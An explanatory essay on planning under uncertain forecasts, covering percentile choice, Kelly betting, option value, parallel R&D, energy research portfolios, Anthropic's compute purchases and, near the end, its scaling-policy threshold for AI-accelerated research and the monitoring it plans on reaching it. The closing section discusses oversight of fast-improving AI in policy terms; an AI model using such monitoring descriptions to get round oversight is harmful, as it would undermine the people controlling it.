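Organisations often skip this calculation and adopt a fixed standard, such as holding enough stock to meet demand 95% of the time. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) observed in *Optimal Inventory Policy* that any such standard contains an unstated judgement about the damage from running out. Similarly, a ministry that plans for the median date assumes that a year late is no worse than a year early, and someone should ask whether its officials accept that assumption.

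Greg_Colbourn (2026), a campaigner, argues in *AI Risk timelines* that AI forecasters should make the year with a 10% chance of AGI the main date they publish. He would also make that year the deadline for preventing a catastrophe, which he thinks requires a global treaty. He made the same case in 2022 in *AGI x-risk timelines*. If astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing this year, he writes, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI. In January 2026 he put the 10% year at 2026, based on combined forecasts from several prediction sites.

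His argument is right to start from the stakes, but 10% doesn't follow from them. The formula gives the 10th percentile only if lateness is nine times as costly, and he considers it much worse than that. A catastrophe also doesn't get steadily worse with each year of delay, since a treaty that comes one day too late may be as useless as one that comes ten years too late. Arrow and colleagues allowed for a fixed penalty of this kind in their work on stocks. For dates, putting off readiness by a year saves one year's cost of being ready and risks the entire damage, with a probability equal to the hazard rate. While the hazard is rising, the delay is worthwhile only if

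hazard rate < yearly cost of being ready / damage

If the damage would be 100 times the yearly cost of preparing, the preparations should be ready before the hazard reaches 1% a year. For human extinction, that threshold would be far lower, provided that the preparations work. Someone who accepts Colbourn's view of the stakes therefore has reason to act well before the 10% year.

The commenters on *AI Risk timelines* mostly dispute the number. One points out that some of the forecasts count a system as AGI if it passes a few tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game, and that passing them wouldn't make it dangerous. Another puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000. The first objection is more useful to a planner, because the forecast date of one milestone doesn't help in preparing for a danger that depends on another.

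The date by which a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening is also a poor headline figure. If the forecast is well calibrated, that date will pass without the breakthrough nine times out of ten, and people who took it for a prediction will trust the next forecast less. Planners can prepare for the 10% date and still publish the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, beside it.

### Planning for the median alone

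Even when the median is the right date to aim for, a plan that works only for that date is risky. In the invented forecast, if the chance rises evenly between the percentiles, the breakthrough has only about a 16% chance of arriving within a year of the median, between 2030 and 2032, so a plan that needs it in that period will probably fail.

The median arrival date may also not be enough to decide whether to build. Suppose the solar capacity pays off only if the breakthrough arrives by 2030, because the building's lease ends then. Although the median is only a year later, in 2031, the chance of arrival by 2030 is about 37%. That is below breakeven, and building would lose about $3 million on average.

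Weather forecasting provides some evidence of what people lose by using a single best guess. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of heavy rain in Europe in the summer of 2014, a single detailed forecast and a probability based on many runs of the model. For users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains heavily. The probability forecast was more useful to every kind of user. Breakthroughs are too rare to test in the same way, but the same reasoning applies, because a single guess is least helpful to people whose breakeven probability is very low or very high.

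### When a good bet could ruin the company

A $40 million loss counts the same in an expected-value calculation whether the company has $50 million or $50 billion. Suppose a company stakes all its capital on a bet like the solar one, and stakes everything again each time it wins. After five such bets, its expected wealth is three times what it started with, but it has a 97% chance of having nothing, because a single failure would ruin it.

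In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The answer is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth, an idea that *The Kelly Criterion* traces back to Bernoulli, centuries earlier. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so this rule never risks everything. If b is the profit per dollar staked when the bet succeeds, the share of capital to stake is

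(b × p − (1 − p)) / b

If the solar project succeeds, it earns $60 million in profit on a $40 million investment, so b is 1.5. At a 50% chance of success, the share of capital to invest is (0.75 − 0.5) / 1.5, or one sixth. The bet is favourable, but under the formula a company would need $240 million in capital to justify investing $40 million.

The table shows what happens to a company that wins one such bet and loses another, the typical result of two bets at even odds.

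| Share of capital staked each time | Change in capital after one win and one loss |
|---|---|
| One twelfth | +3.1% |
| One sixth | +4.2% |
| One third | 0 |
| One half | −12.5% |
| All of it | −100% |

Staking too much is worse than staking too little. A company that believed the chance was 60% when it was really 50% would stake a third of its capital, twice the best stake, and that ten-point error would eliminate its growth. The formula in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives the same result for doubling the best stake on any even-money bet with a small edge. For this reason, *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends staking only part of the Kelly share when the edge may be an overestimate. Staking half the share keeps about three quarters of the growth and makes the swings much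 smaller.

The formula rests on assumptions that few planners can meet. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, list some of them: the same gamble repeats, each result is independent of the others, and the bettor is sure to survive. The bettor must also know the probability and be able to stake any amount. But a breakthrough happens only once, and planners can only estimate its probability. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) calls the assumptions "considerably unrealistic" even for gambling, though many gamblers use the formula anyway.

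A large company can ignore the formula for a small project. If it has $10 billion, the Kelly share is far more than the $40 million it can invest, and expected value is a good enough guide. The exact share also helps little when the project is all or nothing. Kelly's standard is the average logarithm of wealth, and by that measure building the full capacity beats building nothing if the company has more than $120 million. With less than that, it should look for a partner or stay out. Governments that fund many unrelated projects have less reason to worry about any one of them, since a single failure won't stop them from funding the rest.

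The formula treats money that the company doesn't stake as safe, so it is most misleading when staying out is also dangerous. If the breakthrough would put makers of older solar panels out of business, a company that keeps its $40 million may lose everything else, so the capacity is partly insurance. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) describes other situations in which the formula leads to stakes that are too small. It also gives an example in which someone who estimates the odds from past results bets a very different amount from someone who knows them.

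People who fear ruin should take precautions more often than expected value recommends. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, when protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user who wants to minimize the average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, but one who wants to limit very large losses should accept them on 23%. A company worried about ruin should therefore spend less on the solar project if the spending is a gamble, and be more willing to spend if it is protection against a loss.

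### If the true probability is 30% or 70%

The 50% estimate in the solar example could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points. The table shows what the company would do if it knew the true figure.

| True probability | Expected gain from building | Better decision | Kelly share of capital | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$10 million | Don't build | None | $18 million |
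| 50% | +$10 million | Build | One sixth | $20 million |
| 70% | +$30 million | Build | One half | $12 million |

A company that builds because of a 50% forecast loses $10 million on average if the true probability is 30%, and gains $30 million if it is 70%. If the company considers those two probabilities equally likely, it gains $10 million on average, the same as at 50%. If it can't judge how likely each one is, it needs one of the decision rules for ranges. An error in the forecast doesn't change the decision to build as long as the true probability is above 40%, but it greatly changes the size of the stake.

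Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2028, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2045, but the chance by 2031 is really 30%. The median moves more than four years later. A company for which being late is nine times as costly as being early should still be ready in 2028, because its date depends on the 10% point of the forecast. It would do better to question the forecaster about the next two years than about the median.

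Checking that the probability is above 40% is easier than finding its exact value. But telling 50% from 40% would still take nearly 200 independent outcomes, and few forecasters have a record that long. The company may find it easier to lower the breakeven probability. If a grant or a cheaper design cut the cost to $25 million, breakeven would fall to 25%, and building would be the better choice at 30%, 50% or 70%.

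## Waiting, testing first and backing several approaches

The solar manufacturer can wait before deciding whether to build or drop the project. It may be able to run a test first, and if there are several ways to reach the breakthrough, it can pay for more than one attempt.

### A pilot before the full commitment

The capacity costs $40 million and pays $100 million if the breakthrough arrives in time, so at a 50% chance, building now gains $10 million on average. Suppose the company can instead spend $5 million on a pilot line that shows for certain whether the breakthrough is coming. The pilot takes a year, and the sales lost by waiting reduce the payoff from capacity built afterwards to $80 million.

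Half the time the pilot succeeds, and the company builds and makes $40 million. Otherwise it stops, having lost only the cost of the pilot. The expected gain (in millions of dollars) is

0.5 × (80 − 40) − 5 = 15

Testing first is therefore worth $5 million more than building now. Half the time, it saves the company from wasting $40 million, which is worth $20 million on average. But the pilot costs $5 million, and the late start costs $20 million if the breakthrough comes, or $10 million on average.

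Few pilots settle the question completely. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, a good result raises the chance to 80%, and building is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 40, or $24 million. Good results come half the time, so testing first gains 12 − 5, or $7 million. That is less than the $10 million from building now, so the company should build now. The pilot would have to be right 87.5% of the time to match building now. If the pilot took no time, 80% accuracy would be enough, because testing first would gain $15 million.

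The starting probability matters too. The table assumes that the pilot is always right.

| Chance of the breakthrough | Expected gain from building now | Expected gain from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$30 million | −$1 million |
| 30% | −$10 million | $7 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $15 million |
| 70% | $30 million | $23 million |
| 90% | $50 million | $31 million |

Below 12.5% the company should neither test nor build, and above about 58% it should build without testing. A forecast near 50% falls between these thresholds, where a good pilot helps.

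### Option value

Economists call the freedom to decide later an option, after the financial option, which lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't require it. *Real Options*, a chapter on this approach to investment, adds the value of flexibility to a project's ordinary expected value. For the solar capacity, the ordinary value is $10 million and flexibility adds $5 million.

Dixit and Pindyck (1995) set out this approach in *The New Option View of Investment* and describe the shortcomings of the older theory, under which a company invests whenever the expected gain is positive. A company that builds now gives up the chance to learn first, and should count that loss as a cost. Under the older rule, the solar capacity is worth building at any chance above 40%. If the company can run a perfect pilot first, the chance must be above 58% to justify building at once.

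A similar idea came earlier from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that a developer can build on at any time but can never restore. If people will later know more about what the wilderness is worth, even someone who doesn't mind risk has an extra reason to preserve it for now. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, the decision is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn.

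Irreversibility is easy to overlook. If the solar company could resell unused capacity for $10 million, it would gain $15 million on average by building now, the same as by testing first. If the resale price were higher, it should build now.

The two literatures grew up separately, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their concepts are related. The two concepts give different values in the solar example. A company that waits a year and learns nothing has an expected gain of 0.5 × 80 − 40, or zero. A perfect pilot raises that to $20 million before its cost, so the information is worth $20 million to a company that has already decided to wait. But waiting for the pilot's results is only $5 million better than building now. A planner who hears that waiting has a large option value should ask which alternative it was measured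 against.

### When waiting fails

Waiting is useless if no information arrives in time to change the decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher's original argument was about information that comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. For some technologies, the only way to learn is to build, so a company can start with a small plant but gains nothing by waiting. For other technologies, the first clear signal may be the breakthrough itself, as Forethought expects for advanced AI.

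A company that tests first may also enter too late. Even with a perfect pilot, testing first beats building now only if capacity built after the test still pays more than $70 million. If a subsidy expires during the test year and the payoff drops to $60 million, the company should decide now whether to build.

A competitor may also take the whole market while the pilot is running. If building now would prevent this, a 25% chance of it happening is enough to eliminate the advantage of testing first.

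Smaller problems can combine to make testing first worse than building now. Testing first would still be better if late capacity paid $75 million, or if a rival had a 15% chance of taking the market. With both problems, the expected gain from testing first is $9.9 million, slightly less than from building now.

### Several approaches at once

A company that has to start now can still avoid depending on a single approach. Suppose a breakthrough is worth $100 million, and each approach to it costs $10 million and has an independent 50% chance of working. The company needs only one success, so each additional approach adds value only if all the earlier ones fail. The first approach adds $50 million of expected value, the second $25 million, the third $12.5 million and the fourth $6.25 million. The fourth would add less than it costs, so only three are worth running, with a total expected gain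 of $57.5 million after costs.

The economist Richard Nelson worked on this problem at RAND while the US Air Force was paying for competing aircraft and missile designs. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found that the case for parallel projects was strongest when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

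Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through an example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. A fighter prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months to build and has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months of development, while any other needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it develops a good one as long as at least one of them is good.

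Nelson compared building one prototype with building several at once. Scherer objected that Nelson had left out a third option, building them one after another and stopping at the first good one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month of development, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
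| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because a second $10 million prototype often saves the Air Force from a $100 million development. Building them one after another costs the least but takes the longest, so it is better than building both at once if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

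Researchers can also combine the two methods by testing in batches. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and chose five for further experiments. Scherer calculated the best plan for a search in which each test costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, much like early animal tests of possible drugs. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the tests must be run in one year, the best number is 108, with a 66% chance of at least one success. With two yearly rounds, the best plan allows up to 174 tests, and the chance rises to 83%. Adding the second round increases profit substantially because a success in the first makes the second unnecessary. A third and fourth round add little.

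### Approaches that fail together

The calculation for three approaches assumed that their failures were unrelated. Approaches to the same breakthrough often depend on the same idea, and if that idea is wrong, they all fail. Suppose the idea has a 62.5% chance of being right, and that if it is right, each approach has an 80% chance of working. One approach still has a 50% chance overall, but extra approaches help much less than they would if their failures were unrelated.

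| Approaches run at once | Chance of success, independent | Expected gain | Chance of success, shared idea | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $40 million | 50% | $40 million |
| 2 | 75% | $55 million | 60% | $40 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | $57.5 million | 62% | $32 million |
| 4 | 93.75% | $53.75 million | 62.4% | $22.4 million |

If the approaches share an idea, the second only breaks even and the third loses money. No number of approaches can raise the chance of success above 62.5%. An expert's estimate that each approach has a 50% chance is therefore not enough to decide how many to fund. The planner also needs to know how likely the second approach is to work if the first fails, which is 50% if the approaches are independent but only 20% if they share the idea.

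A company with time to spare can still benefit from the second approach by trying it only if the first fails. The second approach would then have a 20% chance of earning $100 million, which is worth $20 million on average, and it would cost $10 million. The company needs it only half the time, so this plan gains $45 million on average, compared with $40 million for running both at once. After two failures, a third approach would have only a 5% chance of working, so the company should stop.

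Adding an approach that looks weaker but depends on a different idea may do better than adding another based on the same idea. An unrelated approach with a 30% chance of working adds $15 million of expected value to the first, while another based on the same idea adds $10 million.

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that researchers often publish both a problem and possible strategies for attacking it. Five laboratories drawing on the same literature may therefore be less independent than they look. Scherer notes a similar danger when a single organisation runs many trials but favors certain technical approaches.

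### Four routes to a bomb

The most famous parallel research effort is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By May 1942, American scientists were considering four ways to produce the material for a bomb's core. Three of them (gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation) would extract a rare form of uranium, and the fourth would make plutonium in a reactor. (Scherer counts five approaches, each with an expected cost of about $100 million.)

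James Conant, the scientist who had to recommend a plan, could back all four methods or only one. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, Conant thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead and wrote that "three months' delay might be fatal." He also worried that scientists whose method he rejected would take their case to the public. He recommended all four, and President Roosevelt agreed after asking whether the money was available.

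The leading methods kept changing. In December 1941, according to Scherer, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge seemed the most promising. Eleven months later, the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts. If Conant had backed only one method, he could easily have chosen the wrong one.

The leaders also saved time by sending the three remaining methods straight to full-scale production without testing them in pilot plants, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). When the first electromagnetic unit started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, shut the unit down for repairs, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Groves accepted such risks because he considered time more valuable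 than money.

The methods also turned out to be useful in combination. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no reliable barrier to separate the uranium, so Groves reduced its role to partly enriching uranium for the electromagnetic plant to finish. In 1944 he added thermal diffusion, which Conant had earlier judged too slow, to supply slightly enriched uranium as well. A model that counts only the first success leaves out this benefit of having several methods.

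The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion. One success can't show that backing every method is usually right, and few planners have a wartime budget. But the case fits Nelson's conditions, except that the full-scale attempts were expensive.

### Which project to try first

A company with time to try projects one after another has to choose an order. Suppose it can use only the best result. A safe project costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of producing something worth $100 million. A risky project costs $15 million and has a 20% chance of producing something worth $200 million. After costs, the expected gain is $40 million for the safe project and $25 million for the risky one, so the safe project looks like the one to try first.

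Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that the company should start with the risky one. His rule gives each project an index, which he called its reservation price. Imagine that the company already has a result worth z. Another project costs c and has a chance p of replacing that result with one worth R, so its expected benefit is p × (R − z). This equals the cost when

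z = R − c/p

The index is therefore how much the company's best result so far must be worth before the project stops being worth trying. It is 100 − 10/0.5 = 80 for the safe project and 200 − 15/0.2 = 125 for the risky one. The company should try the project with the highest index first, and stop once its best result is worth more than the index of every remaining project.

If the company starts with the safe project and it succeeds, the risky project is still worth trying, because its index of 125 is higher than the 100 the company would already have. The company will therefore try the risky project whether or not the safe one succeeds. If it tries the risky project first, there is a 20% chance that the project succeeds and the company doesn't need to spend $10 million on the safe one. Starting with the risky project gains $57 million on average, compared with $55 million for starting with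 the safe one. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work on Weitzman's model, gives a similar explanation, that opening the riskier option first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

The order makes little difference here and even less in Weitzman's own example, where the best order is worth 56.3 and the other 55.9. Giving up too early costs more. A company that ran only the safe project would gain $40 million.

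When all the projects have the same prize, the rule is to start with the one that has the highest probability of success per dollar. A planner choosing between laboratories trying to make the same battery needs to know only each one's chance of success and its cost.

Weitzman warned that his rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the company can afford only one project, it should choose the safe one, which has the higher expected gain. The rule can also fail if the company can run projects at the same time or abandon them halfway, or if the projects share an idea, so that one result changes the odds of the others. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, finds that both the order of testing and the stopping point can change when the searcher may take an option without testing it. This applies to the solar manufacturer, which can build without a pilot.

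### Expert probabilities in an energy budget

Governments face a larger version of this problem when they divide a research budget. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Diaz Anadon, 2016) used expert judgments to work out how the US Department of Energy could divide its spending among six areas.

Between 2009 and 2011, about 100 experts answered questions on 25 technologies. Each expert recommended a research budget for their own area, then estimated what the technologies would cost in 2030 if funding stayed the same, and if it were half, equal to or ten times their recommendation. For each budget they gave three costs, with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the true cost would be lower. The researchers could then see how much improvement the experts expected from more money, and how sure they were of it.

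To keep the calculation manageable, Chan and Diaz Anadon used the answers of one expert per area whose cost estimates were close to the average. They fitted a probability curve to each set of three costs and drew random combinations from the curves. A model of the American energy system then calculated the economic benefits of each combination. After 1,200 runs, they could estimate the average benefit of any division of the budget and search for the best one.

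The table compares actual spending in 2009 with the best way to divide $5 billion a year. The last column is the expected yearly economic benefit in 2030 from one more dollar of yearly research funding.

| Area | 2009 spending | Best share of $5 billion | Benefit of one more dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy storage | $83 million | $660 million | $26 |
| Solar panels | $172 million | $980 million | $26 |
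| Bioenergy | $214 million | $1,190 million | $26 |
| Vehicles | $440 million | $330 million | $20 |
| Nuclear | $514 million | $600 million | $9 |
| Fossil fuels | $701 million | $1,250 million | $5 |

The expert estimates changed the portfolio a great deal. The best budget for storage is eight times what the department spent, while vehicles get less than it spent on them, even though the total budget more than doubles. In an ideal division, the last dollar would bring the same benefit in every area. It brings less in vehicles, nuclear and fossil fuels because the model could not go below the smallest budgets the experts had considered. Without that limit, these areas would get less.

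Chan and Diaz Anadon also compared 2009 spending with the $5.3 billion portfolio that their chosen experts recommended. The larger budget cost $3.2 billion more a year and raised the median economic benefit in 2030 by $29 billion a year. It also made the outcome more uncertain, so a planner who wanted only predictable results would have rejected it. But it raised the chance of keeping American carbon dioxide emissions below 6 billion tonnes in 2050 from 9% to 66%.

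These numbers depend on judgments that may be wrong. By 2017, solar panels cost less than experts had predicted for 2030. In every area, most of the experts recommended more money than the government was spending, and people who work in a field stand to gain from a larger budget for it. The researchers set the correlations between technologies mostly by their own judgment, and assumed that many pairs were independent. They also treated the budget as a single decision, so the model leaves out the value of funding a small project now and expanding it only if it does well.

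Using one expert per area also hides disagreement, and disagreement can be a reason to spread the money. Diaz Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2016) argue in *Too Early to Pick Winners* that governments should diversify when experts disagree about which technologies will respond to funding. *Low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree* (2022) keeps the experts' views separate and rejects a portfolio only if another one does better under every plausible set of beliefs. Several portfolios usually remain, but planners can narrow the choice without first agreeing on whose probabilities are right. Milford, Henrion and colleagues (2021) describe a framework for estimating a portfolio's chance of meeting national technology goals. Officials can later compare that estimate with what happened.

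## How companies and governments plan

A company can go bankrupt if it misjudges one very large order, whereas a government that misjudges its research budget wastes some money. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described this kind of order in unusual detail.

### Ordering computing power two years ahead

AI companies need data centres to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei when to expect "a country of geniuses in a data center". This is Amodei's name for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can use the same software as office workers.

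Amodei gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and later in the conversation raised that to 95% or more. His remaining doubt came from events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and from work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. He had only a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to three years.

Building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, so he had to decide in early 2026 what Anthropic would need in late 2027. The company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was roughly $10 billion and had been growing about tenfold a year. If that growth continued, Anthropic could afford $1 trillion a year of computing power by the end of 2027. The table shows what happens if Anthropic orders that much and growth falls short.

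| Revenue growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1,000 billion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that even with revenue of $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". That example is weaker than the ones in the table. If revenue were still growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion about five weeks later, so a $1 trillion bill would be ruinous only if growth had slowed sharply. A year's delay is much harder to survive. Amodei therefore ordered hundreds of billions of dollars' worth instead of trillions, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

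### What the order implies about costs

Amodei also gave a simplified model of the business. A company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half of it on research and half on serving customers. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

In this model, each dollar of serving capacity earns $3. Being a dollar of capacity short costs the company $2 in profit, while a dollar of idle capacity costs $1. Under the rule for choosing which percentile of a forecast to prepare for, the company should order enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand. Researchers can also use idle capacity, so it isn't wasted. Ordinary profit and loss therefore favours ordering for more than the median demand, and only the risk of ruin explains a smaller order.

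If tenfold growth has a 50% chance, the breakeven rule supports refusing an order sized for it only when the loss if growth falls short is larger than the gain if it comes. That is easy to believe, since a bankrupt company also loses all its later profits. But Amodei's 50% was for the technology, and he thought that trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or at a stretch five. If there is an even chance that the technology comes in time and an even chance that customers then adopt it fast enough, the order has only a 25% chance of paying off, and he should refuse it unless the gain is more than three times the loss. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a cautious order that he privately doubts his forecast of the technology.

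### Patel's objection

Patel thought the purchases did not fit the forecast. He put human wages at about $50 trillion a year, and argued that a company expecting AI of this quality within three years should want as much computing power as it can get. Slow adoption by customers need not limit the company, because the AI could start its own companies or work on better AI. Even if the technology took the full three years, he said, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei's position seemed to him compatible with expecting trillions of dollars of value in about ten years.

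Amodei replied that the industry as a whole was already building at that rate. It would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and roughly triple the figure each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He expected trillions in revenue before 2030. But if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had ordered for the earlier date would be bankrupt before then.

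The risk of bankruptcy is more relevant to a single company than the industry's figures are, because revenue that arrives next year can't pay this year's bills. Patel himself allowed a year for clinical trials before AI-designed drugs earned anything, and Amodei considered a delay of that length fatal. Patel's objection is stronger for a company with enough cash to wait. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amazon planned capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion. Both have large older businesses that can pay the bills if AI revenue comes late.

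### Revenue and purchases since February

By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The quarterly figures below combine data from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing to sell shares, and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
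|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | −$0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss came after Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, which suggests that it had ordered too little in advance. In the interview, Amodei had said that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. That is true if capacity is fixed, but a company that underestimates demand and can buy more capacity at short notice may keep its customers and still lose money.

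Even so, the year's results support his refusal to order $1 trillion a year. At the third quarter's pace, annualised revenue would reach about $120 billion by the end of 2026, slightly more than tenfold growth for the year. But over a full year that pace would produce less than fivefold growth, so revenue would be only about $570 billion by the end of 2027, leaving Anthropic more than $400 billion a year short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, though it would have to pick up a great deal to close that gap.

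Anthropic has since committed to buying far more computing power. By early November its commitments came to $895.4 billion over many years, as Rijo reports. If spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The company is therefore still betting on growth, but on much less than a tenfold rise.

Some contracts also limit losses if the bet fails. inter.capital, an investment site, describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side can end with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could owe up to $45 billion under the full contract, but only about $3.75 billion after giving notice. However, SpaceX can withdraw the capacity just as easily. Selling shares also reduces the risk, since shareholders can't demand their money back when revenue is late. Anthropic proposed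 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

### Triggers instead of dates

Amodei had to bet on a date because data centres take so long to build. Planners with quicker measures available can instead decide in advance what they will do when a particular event happens. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their assumptions once AI systems do more than half of AI research. They also suggest that governments continue to support innovation whatever the timeline.

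A trigger has to come early enough for the response to be ready. If a capability grows by steady doublings, the planner should set the trigger at

dangerous level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose a government thinks AI agents become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and its defences take a year to build. If the length of task they can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year, so the government should start building when agents reach 20-hour tasks. If the doubling time is really three months, it should start at 10 hours. A planner who uses a trigger like this doesn't need to forecast when agents will become dangerous, but still needs to forecast how fast they will improve.

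### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic uses a trigger of this kind for the risk that AI will speed up its own development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company can plausibly attribute to automated research and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

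Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective, because the ninefold gain happens twice. Researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, since computing power for training grows no faster than before. Experiments also need computing power, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, roughly the square of the algorithmic speedup. Keeping up the pace as ideas get harder to find might require a tenfold speedup.

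To reach the threshold, the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and the word "expect" mattered in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's share filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both judgments can be correct, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

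Measurements could not settle the matter because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated recent progress at about twice the earlier pace. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

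Experts who looked at the same evidence also disagreed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in a private version that the true factor might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks it has by now.

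When Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It does not plan to stop training. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at certain thresholds unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor reports that it dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors would not have stopped with it.

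### Acting on expected or observed capability

A planner who acts on expected capability may pay for protection that nobody needs, but waiting to observe the capability may leave too little time to prepare. For example, the faster pace at Anthropic began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate thirteen months later. At double speed, the company would have made more than two years of ordinary progress in that time.

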